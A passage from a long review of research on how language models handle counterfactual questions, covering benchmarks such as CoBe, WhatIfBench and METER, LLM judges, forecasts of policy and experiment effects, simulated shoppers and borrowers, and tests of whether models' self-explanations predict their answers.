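| Getting a quantity wrong | A film shows only in cinemas and takes $150 million there. Suppose it had also been released for streaming. | Digital sales are impressive, with no fall in cinema takings. |
| Changing an unstated background fact | Sato walks east at 8 AM, facing the sun. Suppose it had been 6 PM. | She faces the setting sun. |

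The accuracy scores, averaged over the three phrasings, were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.4% |
| Gemma-27B | 48.5% |
| Phi-4 | 43.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 36.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 33.6% |

The top three were their developers' leading models in spring 2026, and the researchers let them reason before answering. Because the model has to write a text that passes every check, it could not score near 50% by guessing, as it could on a yes/no test. Gemma-27B, a much smaller open model, came within 4 points of Claude Opus 4.7. Raghavan and colleagues take this as a sign that greater size alone does little to improve counterfactual reasoning.

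#### The comet and the broken femur

Two of the stories show what tends to go wrong. In one, Professor Vance has noticed that the night sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on the way to his observatory. One night he drove in silence, and clouds hid a rare comet. If he had listened to classical music, the clouds should still have hidden the comet, because music does not affect the weather. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead predicted a clear sky and a brilliant view.

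In the other story, a surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and schedules an operation. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to suppose that he had recommended physiotherapy instead. The fracture does not depend on his recommendation, so it should stay. In the sample answer, baffled staff raise the matter with the hospital's medical board. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the scan to show an intact bone and inflamed soft tissue, which made physiotherapy a sensible treatment.

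Both rewrites read well. Each describes a likely situation in which the new condition holds, so each would answer an associational question. Clear skies usually go with Vance's music, and patients sent to physiotherapy usually don't have a freshly broken femur.

Changing events that are not downstream is therefore the most revealing of the five errors. Even someone who understood the question could leave a downstream event unchanged, because they overlooked it or lacked a fact. But a model that mends a broken bone in its rewrite to justify a recommendation seems to be answering a different question. Such a rewrite is also useless for some purposes: a hospital, for example, couldn't use a version in which the decision was good to find out whether its staff would have reported a bad one.

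According to Raghavan and colleagues, models made this error more often than they overlooked downstream events or chose the wrong connecting word. The models also tended to treat events that merely occur together as cause and effect. GPT-5.4-Pro was better than average at keeping the other events unchanged but did worst of the three leading models on quantities.

Some of the expected answers are doubtful. In one scenario, the narrator goes to a temple for a morning ceremony, hears that parking nearby fills up early, and leaves home before sunrise. When asked to make parking plentiful, GPT-5.4-Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise. The checklist counts this as an error, on the grounds that a morning ceremony requires an early start anyway. But many readers would take the parking as the reason for leaving so early, in which case the departure time depends on the parking. The request was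 also just to edit the text so that it "reflects abundant parking all morning", not to predict what would have happened.

### What a request for a rewrite means

Someone who asks for a rewrite may just want a story that makes sense. If so, changing the scan would be reasonable, because the new scan would explain why the surgeon recommended physiotherapy. CoBe counts this backtracking reading as wrong.

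The case for backtracking is strongest when the changed condition is the last event in the text. In one scenario, faulty wiring and uncomfortable seats give an audience a terrible experience, and the model has to suppose that the experience was excellent. On the standard reading, the model has nothing to work out, because the text mentions no effects of the experience. The sample answer keeps the bad wiring and seats and adds that the audience had an excellent experience despite them. In Claude Opus 4.7's answer, the wiring works and the seats are comfortable, which may well be what a person making this request would want.

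Even the official explanations sometimes backtrack. In one case, Alonso, a poor backgammon player, rolls good dice and wins, and the model is asked to suppose that he had been a good player and lost. Claude Opus 4.7 gave him bad dice, but the checklist requires the dice to stay good. According to the explanation, he could still have lost to a brilliant opponent. But a stronger opponent would also change the background factors.

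Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado found in *Back on track* (2013) that people's readiness to backtrack depends partly on whether a question draws attention to causes or to effects. The order of the questions matters too. *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (2026) compared several computational models with existing results of this kind. The model that fit best backtracks and lets earlier answers influence later ones.

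A request for a rewrite covers both causes and effects. Stories usually tell causes first, so the writer has to describe the scan before the recommendation, and this order may encourage backtracking. This is a conjecture, because the experiments were on people and did not involve rewriting.

Raghavan and colleagues have two replies to the suggestion that models misread the request, but neither settles the matter. The first is that the three phrasings produced almost the same scores. All three are requests for a rewritten text, though, so comparing them cannot show whether asking for a rewrite causes the problem. The second is that human raters largely agreed with CoBe's verdicts. But the raters had instructions to reject any answer that changed events the supposition would not affect, including an example of a backtracking answer marked as wrong. Their agreement shows that people can apply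 CoBe's rule, but not that they would read the request the same way without it.

A better test would be to ask the same models a direct question about each story, such as whether clouds would still have hidden the comet. If a model's answer was yes but its rewrite described a clear sky, the problem would lie in how it interpreted the request rather than in its causal knowledge.

Backtracking is a better defense of the femur rewrite than of the comet one. The fracture is a cause of the surgeon's decision, so changing it explains the new decision. The weather would explain the music only if clear evenings put Vance in the mood for it, which is possible, but nothing in the text suggests it.

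### WhatIfBench

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked language models much broader questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. They chose 220 questions for their benchmark, WhatIfBench, from 611 candidates on websites such as Quora, xkcd's *What If* and a forum for alternative history. The benchmark has 113 questions on science and technology, 79 on history and society, and 28 that combine the two.

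Nobody knows the right answer to most of these questions, so Wang and colleagues score the explanation instead of the outcome. A language model, GPT-5.4, first splits each answer into claims and labels the relations between them. One question is about what would have happened if American women had flown combat missions in the Second World War. According to one answer, deaths among women pilots would have forced Americans to confront questions about women's citizenship. A graph of the answer would show the deaths and the debate as two claims, with an arrow from the first to the second. Only causal relations count toward the score, not contrasts, background remarks or sequences in time.

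GPT-5.4 then gives the answer two scores:

- The **process score** is the share of causal arrows that the answer explicitly supports. GPT-5.4 checks each arrow separately and has instructions to reject it when in doubt. An arrow fails, for example, if the answer mentions both claims but leaves the reader to connect them.
- The **rubric score** measures how well the answer meets criteria specific to the question. GPT-5.4 marks each criterion from 1 to 10, and the score is the total as a share of the maximum. The answer about women pilots received 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5, which is 25 out of 50, or 50%.

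The final score is the average of the two. Wang and colleagues also labelled the faults in weak answers, those with a final score below 60. A *causal gap* is an unsupported link or a missing step, and *premise drift* is a departure from the supposition; an answer can have both.

| Model | Process score | Rubric score | Final score | Weak answers with causal gaps | Weak answers with premise drift |
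|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 | 49.3% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 | 60.6% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 | 61.9% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 | 70.3% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 | 59.9% | 38.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 | 66.5% | 38.6% |

For comparison, answers that only restated the question scored 6.04, and Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, scored 40.80. Asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its score by less than one point. All six models' process scores were 8 to 16 points higher on science and technology than on history and society.

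Causal gaps were the most common fault in every model's weak answers. This is partly a result of the method, because unsupported causal links lower the process score, which helps determine whether an answer counts as weak. Premise drift, where an answer departs from the supposition, is more informative. It occurred at most about half as often in GPT-5.5's weak answers as in Claude Opus 4.7's. But the percentages do not show how often each fault occurs across all of a model's answers.

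An explanation can get a high process score and still be false, because a link counts as supported if the answer clearly states that one thing would lead to another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method as a diagnostic tool.

#### Opposite rules about the past

WhatIfBench can reward backtracking, which CoBe penalises. The first criterion for the question about women pilots requires a credible earlier change, such as different attitudes to women in aviation, that would have made the policy possible. The answer went straight to the consequences and scored 3 out of 10 on this criterion. On the standard reading, that is the right approach, apart from a short transition to the changed condition, and inventing a different history of American attitudes would be backtracking.

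The different rule makes sense for a forum on alternative history, where readers want to know how the new situation came about. But a model may sometimes score low on WhatIfBench because it backtracks too little, and low on CoBe because it backtracks too much. The two benchmarks therefore measure different abilities, although both sets of researchers call them counterfactual reasoning.

WhatIfBench may also measure how well a model writes explanations in general. Wang and colleagues compared the six models' ranking on WhatIfBench with their ranking on a general ability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means the same order. It was only 0.37 for CounterBench, which asks yes/no questions about invented events. Six models are too few for firm conclusions, but a test of a separate counterfactual skill would probably not track general ability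 so closely.

GPT-5.5 scored 83.57% on CounterBench in this study, whereas Clarke and colleagues had reported about 50% for the same model. The higher score strengthens the suspicion that a problem with their prompt or scoring lowered their result.

### Three questions about one text

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested in *METER* whether counterfactual questions are harder than other causal questions about the same text. Their benchmark has 4,145 passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. One is about a cause or effect in the passage, another is about the result of a new action, and the third is about what would have happened if an earlier event had been different.

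In one passage, a blocked artery reduces the blood supply to a patient's heart. The blockage goes untreated for four hours, during which heart muscle dies. The questions are what caused the poor blood supply, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether less muscle would have died if they had found the blockage at the first screening. Each question has five options, so guessing would score about 20%.

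The scores without worked examples in the prompt were:

| | Cause or effect | New action | Changed past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The human scores come from five students who answered questions on 100 of the passages. Their accuracy fell by about 5 points from the first kind of question to the third, while the models' fell by about 20. The passage is the same for each kind of question, so its subject and length cannot explain the drop.

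The type of mistake also varied with the type of question. When Gemini 3 Flash got a question about a cause or effect wrong, it most often chose a true but irrelevant fact from the passage. About half of its wrong answers about a changed past had no basis in the passage, and about a quarter contradicted the passage or the question. Li and colleagues conclude that models rely less on the text as the questions become more hypothetical. In a small experiment, marking the relevant sentences in the prompt raised accuracy by 4.6 points on the changed-past questions and by about 3 points on the others. Failure to use the text therefore seems to be only part of the difficulty.

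Another part may come from how the researchers made the questions. The right answers about causes and effects came from existing datasets, and the passage often states them outright. For the other two kinds of question, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the new condition and wrote the right answer, and people then edited both. Humans scored 91%, which suggests that most of these answers are sound, but the models may have lost some points on questions where the answer marked as right is less certain.

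The changed-past questions do not necessarily require abduction either. In the heart example, the passage states that the muscle died gradually while the artery was blocked, so the reader can apply this rule without inferring anything hidden about the patient.

### Language models as judges

METER's questions are multiple choice, so a program can mark the answers. CoBe and WhatIfBench use a language model to judge free text, and the choice of judge can greatly affect the results. In the sentence-writing test by Kochelka and colleagues, switching to a different judge more than tripled the measured penalty for false data.

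CoBe uses Claude Opus 4.7 as both the judge and one of the models tested. It gave its own answers the lowest score of the three leading models, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. But another judge might have scored them lower still, and Raghavan and colleagues do not report results from one.

Raghavan and colleagues compared Claude's verdicts with those of three human experts on 100 answers from a single model. A majority of the experts accepted 67 answers, and Claude accepted 48. In 21 of the 23 disagreements, the experts accepted the answer and Claude rejected it. Raghavan and colleagues explain that some of these answers required specialist knowledge, such as what a catalyst does, and that others contained grammatical errors or ambiguities that the experts had let pass.

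If Claude was equally strict with the other models, CoBe's scores are well below what human experts would have given, but a sample from one model is not enough to correct them. The order of the leading models is also uncertain, because the 19-point difference between judge and experts is much larger than the gap of about 3 points between GPT-5.4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

The experts also disagreed with each other, and were unanimous on only 65 of the 100 answers. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude's agreement with the majority verdict was 0.55, which Raghavan and colleagues present as better than the agreement among people. This comparison favors Claude, because a majority vote evens out individual raters' errors. Agreement between Claude and a single expert averaged 0.46, compared with 0.52 between two experts.

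WhatIfBench has a different potential conflict of interest, because its judge, GPT-5.4, comes from OpenAI, which also developed the top-scoring GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The six models ranked in the same order, and their final scores changed by 0.63 points on average and 1.57 at most. GPT-5.5 rose slightly to 65.06, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fell slightly to 58.90. This is good evidence that a bias towards OpenAI's models does not explain GPT-5.5's first place.

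WhatIfBench's final scores also followed human judgements fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human raters. However, both judges used the same instructions and criteria, so changing the judge could not reveal a fault in those. One result suggests that the instructions are very strict. People who checked the graphs accepted more than 93% of the causal relations GPT-5.4 had extracted, yet the process scores mean that GPT-5.4, as judge, accepted only 54% to 66% of the arrows in an average answer. The two checks may have used different standards, but a model could evidently lose many points for leaving implicit a link that a human reader would accept.

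## Comparison with outcomes measured in the world

In most of the prose tests, a person or another language model decides which answers are right. When a question concerns a real policy, price or loan, researchers can sometimes check the answer against measurements. This is difficult because nobody can observe the same person or country both with and without the change. Statisticians call this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*.

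Researchers estimate counterfactual outcomes by comparing groups. If a lottery decides who gets a place on a training course, winners and losers should be much alike beforehand, so the difference between their later earnings is an estimate of the course's average effect. Without a lottery, researchers need stronger assumptions. A method economists call *difference-in-differences* assumes that two groups would have followed the same trend if neither had been treated differently. Suppose some day-care centres begin to fine parents who collect their children late. Late pickups rise from 10 to 18 a week at these centres and from 10 to 11 at similar centres without fines. If the assumption holds, the fined centres would have had 11 late pickups a week without the fine, so the fine added 7.

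Neither comparison shows whether a particular parent would have come on time. Researchers can therefore use real data to check a model's predictions about averages, but seldom about single cases. Averages are also easier to predict. Because a lottery picks winners at random, the winners would have earned the same on average as the losers without the course. A model can get this average right by knowing what such courses usually do, without inferring background factors from what happened to a particular person.

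### Forty policies with published effects

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested models on 40 cases from 11 countries, most of them government policies, whose effects economists and social scientists had already measured. Each prompt named the policy, the country and the year. In 26 cases, the model had to predict what would have happened to some outcome without the policy, answering "increase", "decrease" or "no significant change". The other 14 were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a rise in the minimum wage had reduced employment.

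The study labels each case obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive by how the finding compares with what an informed layperson would expect. Four models answered every question ten times with each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials. They were right 79.6% of the time overall, 98.7% on the yes/no questions and 69.3% on the direction questions.

The yes/no score means very little, because a model could get all 14 questions right by always answering no. The direction questions are more informative, though "no significant change" is never the right answer.

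The models did worst on two counterintuitive cases. When day-care centres in Israel introduced fines for late pickup, parents came late more often, apparently because the fine turned a moral obligation into a service with a price. The models predicted this correctly in 39% of trials. They were right in 38% of trials about the effect of American laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Supporters expect such laws to deter criminals, but the study used to score the models' answers found that the laws increased violent crime. Yanjie He acknowledges that researchers still debate this finding.

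The scores on the direction questions, by model and by prompt, were:

| | All direction questions | Counter-intuitive ones |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% |
| **Prompt** | | |
| Structured list of causes, then an answer | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Chain of thought | 93.1% | 83.8% |
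| Plain question | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| "Experienced econometrician" role | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Claim that analysts saw no effect | 34.2% | 41.6% |

The last two prompts probably scored badly partly because of the answer key. In the econometrician role, 65% of the models' errors were answers of "no significant change", so any prompt that made the models more cautious would lower their scores.

#### Does intuition explain the errors?

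Yanjie He concludes that models know the relevant facts but fail to reason with them when the facts contradict intuition. The main evidence is that chain of thought, compared with the plain question, raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious direction questions but by only 13.8 points on counter-intuitive ones. A higher starting point does not explain the smaller gain, because the counter-intuitive questions started at 70% and the obvious ones cannot have started above about 73%.

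But there were only eight counter-intuitive direction questions. With chain of thought, the models got 16.2% of these trials wrong, equivalent to failing 1.3 of the eight cases every time, so one or two unusual cases could produce the whole difference. The study's statistical analysis found that chain of thought multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 17 in obvious cases and about 5 in counter-intuitive ones (p < 0.001). The analysis allows for some cases being harder than others, but not for chain of thought helping more in some cases than in others of the same kind, so it probably overstates the certainty. It also includes the yes/no questions, which make up 13 of the 21 counter-intuitive cases and which the models almost always got right anyway.

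Overall accuracy gives little evidence that intuition caused the errors. The models scored 68.2% on obvious direction questions and 69.0% on counter-intuitive ones, and three of the four did better on the counter-intuitive questions than on direction questions as a whole. Without the day-care and handgun cases, accuracy on the other six counter-intuitive questions averages about 79%. Differences between cases account for about two-thirds of the variation that remains after the analysis takes the three labels into account. Yanjie He also calls intuitiveness the dominant factor because of this figure, but it points to something other than the labels that makes some cases hard.

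The labels are uncertain because educated readers evidently differ on which findings are surprising. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predicted the results of all 40 studies. They were right 63% to 65% of the time, and their agreement was only fair (0.32, where 1 is perfect).

The wording of the questions may explain some of the errors. In the invented day-care figures above, there were 10 late pickups before the fine and 18 after it, and there would have been 11 without it. The answer key lists "decrease" because 11 is fewer than the actual 18. But the question doesn't specify that comparison, and someone who compared 11 with the earlier 10 could fairly answer "no significant change".

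A model that recalls the finding correctly must still reverse it to answer the question. The fine increased lateness, so the expected answer is "decrease". When the right answer was "increase", 72% of the models' errors were "decrease". Yanjie He attributes these errors to intuition, but failing to reverse the effect would produce the same errors. It would also explain why models missed nearly a third of the obvious questions, where intuition should have led to the right answer, and why writing out the reasoning helped so much. Asking the same models whether each policy had raised or lowered the outcome would test this explanation.

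#### Whether models remember the studies

GPT-5.2 may have done so well because it had memorized the findings. Yanjie He chose studies prominent enough to appear in training data, then checked whether models did better on those with more citations, and they did not (p = 0.84). Yanjie He interprets this as evidence against the view that language models are causal parrots.

A null result from 40 well-known studies cannot rule out recall, since a model may know all of them. Citation counts are also a poor measure of what a model will recall when asked a particular question. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, used a heart-drug trial for which experts had listed the *confounders*, variables that affect both whether patients take their pills and whether they die. When the question named the trial, GPT-4o and Claude recalled details that were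 not in the prompt. When the question described the same situation without the name, models were only slightly more likely to choose the experts' confounders than other variables. Models therefore don't always recall relevant facts from their training data. Yanjie He's prompts make recall easier because they name the policy, the country and the year.

### Forecasts of experiments with unpublished results

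Recall may also contribute to the 78% accuracy that *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports on 276 experiments from well-known economics publications. To rule it out, researchers need to test the model on results that were unpublished when its training ended.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, obtained such results from public registries, where economists describe their experiments in advance. Models without internet access read the plans and predicted the size of each effect. One question was how much a set of pricing schemes would change the probability that a shop visitor bought something. Vivalt compared the forecasts with results that first became public after each model's knowledge cutoff. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them randomised experiments.

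GPT-6 Astra, whose knowledge ends in April 2026, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released from May onwards. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be about 0.8 points. Predicting the average effect in the other papers every time would have given a median error of 0.082. The gap is wider for the mean squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes:

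| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

Some of the error comes from chance variation in the experiments. Where the papers gave enough information to subtract this variation, GPT-6 Astra's error fell to about 0.015. The models also gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. Five of the six judged their uncertainty fairly well, with ranges that contained the result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, and its ranges contained the result 65.3% of the time.

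This is much better evidence than Yanjie He's that models can work out average effects they have not read about. Some results might have leaked into the training data through talks or early drafts, but the models still beat the benchmark after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those they had predicted best. The benchmark is fairly easy to beat, though, because an average of unrelated experiments is a crude forecast, and Vivalt did not collect human forecasts for the same questions. Most of the 14,103 questions originally drawn from the plans also dropped out, mainly because no published number matched them, and those that remain may be easier to predict.

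### Simulated people and treatment effects

Vivalt asked models to predict the effect directly. A more common method is to have a model answer in the role of many imaginary people, only some of whom receive the treatment, and compare the two groups' answers.

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's predictions with the measured effects in 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. The predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects, including those from studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. But the predicted effects were too large, around twice the real ones according to Steve Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study. GPT-4 could often predict which of two messages would persuade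 more people, but not how many people either would persuade.

Simulated answers can look realistic and still give the wrong treatment effect. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) to simulate a climate-psychology experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual participants' answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, about the same as those of simple regressions fitted to human answers. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

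The two kinds of error can differ because a treatment effect is the difference between outcomes with and without the treatment. If a simulation overstates everyone's support for a policy by 10 points in both conditions, the errors cancel and the effect is right. A simulation that overstates support by 10 points only with the treatment gives more accurate answers on average, but its estimate of the effect is wrong by 10 points. Li and Ji chose the prompt that best reproduced individual answers in the untreated group, and it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of what people would do for the environment, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

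### What else changes with a price

Simulated effects can also be wrong because the simulation changes more conditions than the experimenter intended. Gui and Toubia (2025) studied this problem using prices in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*.

Suppose a carton of juice and a rival brand normally cost $5 each, and 60% of shoppers buy the juice. Each dollar the juice costs above the rival lowers that share by 20 percentage points. If the shop raises the juice to $7 and leaves the rival at $5, only 20% of shoppers will buy the juice. If a model's prompt gives only the juice's $7 price, the model may simulate an expensive shop where the rival costs $6.50. The difference is then only 50 cents, and 50% of the simulated shoppers buy the juice. The simulation would show a loss of 10 points when the real loss is 40.

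The 50% is the wrong answer to what happens when one shop raises the price of its juice, because the shop's other prices changed too. The two groups of simulated shoppers differ in more than the price of juice, so the comparison is *confounded*. The 50% could still be a good answer to the associational question of how many people buy the juice in shops where it costs $7.

#### The forty products

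Gui and Toubia tested this with 40 products from Walmart's website, including Coca-Cola, cat food and batteries. They varied each price from zero to twice the regular price in steps of 20% and asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in details that the prompt left out. When the price was higher, the model filled in a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product, and a longer shelf life. Today's price cannot have affected what the shopper paid on an earlier visit. The model filled in a different background to account for the new price, much as in backtracking.

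To see whether this affected purchases, the researchers asked similar questions of a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans. Fewer people said they would buy a product as its price rose. GPT-4o-mini's simulated shoppers bought most at medium prices, even after the researchers left out the price of zero. The human answers are intentions, not purchases, but a model that simulates the survey should still match them.

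#### Adding controls

Stating the missing details in the prompt can help, but it can also introduce new errors. When Gui and Toubia gave each simulated shopper an age, an income and other personal characteristics, the demand curve improved but was still off. They then fixed the price of a product competing with Coca-Cola at $8.26, Coca-Cola's own regular price. This made the competitor's price too important, and the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers don't all switch at the same price, because many of them never look at the competitor's price and some simply prefer Coca-Cola.

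This problem doesn't arise in ordinary data analysis, where a statistician adjusts for a competitor's price after people have shopped, so the adjustment cannot influence what they bought. In a simulation, the extra detail is part of the prompt and can affect the simulated shopper's choice. With data from another group of people, the average error in the predicted probability of buying was 22.5 percentage points when the prompt included 14 demographic details. It fell to 9.7 points when the researchers added a score for how easily the person spends money, but rose to about 19 points once the prompt included 30 characteristics.

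#### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia argue that the underlying problem is ambiguity, because the same prompt can be read as an associational question or an interventional one. If the two questions have different answers, no single answer can be right for both, however capable the model is.

The proposed solution is to describe the experiment in the prompt. The new prompt explains that the price is drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the draw. A random price carries no information about the shop, so a high price is no reason to assume a more expensive shop. Experimenters usually hide the design from human participants, who might otherwise try to behave as expected. Hiding it doesn't create the same problem with people, because they have real past purchases and don't invent new ones when they see a price.

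The new prompt reduced the error for every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very large. The new prompt also changed the model's role from answering as a customer to predicting as an expert in customer behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from the new role, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

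Fine-tuning on the human answers made a much larger difference. Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o-mini on three groups of products and tested it on a fourth:

| GPT-4o-mini | Average error |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, design hidden | 53.2 points |
| No fine-tuning, design described | 39.7 points |
| Fine-tuned, design hidden throughout | 13.4 points |
| Fine-tuned, design described throughout | 11.3 points |

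Describing the design mattered more when the data included Amazon purchase records, which contain no cases of people deciding not to buy. The error was 23.3 points when the design was left out of both training and testing, and 12.0 points when it was described in both. Describing it only in testing reduced the error to 12.6 points, so most of the benefit came from making the test question clear.

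### A known loan at another interest rate

Forecasts of experiments concern averages over groups of people, but Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, asked about individual cases with known outcomes. The study used three-year personal loans from the American platform LendingClub. Most of its results come from GPT-3.5. The manuscript dates from June 2024, although Yang did not post it until August 2026.

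In one example, GPT-3.5 had to predict how a loan would have turned out at 13.08% interest instead of 14.99%. The prompt described the borrower, who had repaid the loan in full after 36 months at the higher rate, and included a statistical model's prediction that the borrower would have finished in 8 months. GPT-3.5 wrote a discussion among four imaginary credit experts and predicted full repayment in 22 months.

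Answering this question properly requires abduction. Someone who took the full 36 months at the higher rate probably had little money to spare or no wish to finish early. On the platform's average loan of $12,647, the lower rate would save about $12 a month, hardly enough to explain finishing 14 months sooner. None of the four imaginary experts mentions the 36 months, which is the best evidence about this loan. They start from the statistical prediction of 8 months and move towards the average duration of repaid loans, which would be a sensible way to forecast a new loan.

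#### The evidence that Yang offers

Yang acknowledges that no one can check these answers directly and offers two indirect tests. The first is whether GPT-3.5 can predict how loans turned out at their actual rates. With the best prompt, which included a machine-learning program's prediction, GPT-3.5's predictions explained 2.84% of the variation in lenders' returns. Those of a program designed for the task explained 3.48%. Yang calls the two results comparable, but both leave more than 96% of the variation unexplained.

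The role in the prompt also had a large effect. GPT-3.5 predicted that 1.7% of loans would default when it answered as the borrower and 36.1% when it answered as a credit expert. The actual rate was 12.3%. This strengthens the suspicion that changing the role from customer to expert contributed to the improvement that Gui and Toubia found.

The second test checks the answers against two rules. A borrower who defaulted would still have defaulted at a higher interest rate, and one who repaid would still have repaid at a lower rate. GPT-3.5's answers followed the first rule in 85.3% of cases and the second in 99.6%. In a sample of 10,000 loans, GPT-4o's answers always followed both. The rules are reasonable, but a model that ignored the new rate and repeated the actual outcome would also follow them every time.

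Yang also compares default rates under an alternative set of interest rates, which were 0.2 percentage points lower on average. The statistical model predicted that defaults would fall from 12.34% to 6.22%, while GPT-3.5 predicted a fall to 9.65%. Yang considers the smaller fall more believable and credits GPT-3.5 with correcting the statistical model. Yang may be right, but part of the fall GPT-3.5 predicted comes from predictions that break the first rule, in which some borrowers who had defaulted would have repaid at a higher interest rate.

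The problem with prices could affect loans too. Lenders usually charge riskier borrowers higher rates, so if the rate is lowered, a model may predict the outcome for a safer borrower. Describing the borrower and the original outcome in the prompt makes this error less likely, but the prompt does not include the reason for the different rate.

#### How researchers could check such answers

A lender could provide a better test by randomly assigning similar applicants one of two interest rates within a fair range. Researchers would give a model the loans made at the higher rate and ask whether each would have defaulted at the lower one. They would then compare the predicted default rate with the actual default rate among borrowers who received the lower interest rate.

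Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) did this kind of check for job training in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*. They used machine learning, though not a language model, to predict from American tax records what trainees would have earned without the training. They compared the resulting estimates with those from 37 randomised trials. The typical error was about as large as that of the trials.

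Even a model that predicted this default rate correctly could be wrong about which borrowers the lower interest rate would have kept from defaulting. Predictions about individuals are often poor even when they can be checked against real responses. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers gave language models a person's answers to more than 500 questions and had them predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. The average correlation with the person's real responses was only 0.20. For the borrower who repaid at 14.99%, there is no outcome at a different rate to compare with a prediction. Randomly assigning interest rates would not supply one, just as a drug trial cannot show which patients recovered because of the drug.

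## Asking a model how its own answer would change

Researchers can test a prediction about how a model's own answer would change by changing the prompt and running the model again, whereas a lender can't repeat a past loan under different conditions. If the model always picks its most probable continuation, its answer depends only on the prompt and the weights, so there are no hidden background factors to infer. But most chatbots choose partly at random, so two runs with the same prompt may differ. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not definitive evidence about whether a model's explanation is accurate.

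### Predicting answers from an explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a reader predict its answers to related questions, a property the paper calls *counterfactual simulatability*. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered the opposite.

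For each explanation, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote ten related yes/no questions. Human readers judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers discarded the questions where it did not. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered as the reader expected. It was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Explanations that readers found more convincing did not have higher precision, so training a model to please its readers may not make its explanations more informative.

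Precision also credits an explanation for predictions that a reader could have made without it. Someone who knew only GPT-4's answer about the BLT might have made the same guess about pork belly. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compared predictions with and without the explanation. They used real records, such as those of heart patients, and paired each with another that differed in at most two details. Five language models predicted how the model under test would classify the second record. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

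(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 6/20, or 30%. The 18 models in the study, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 11% and 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes a similar before-and-after comparison using both human readers and language models.

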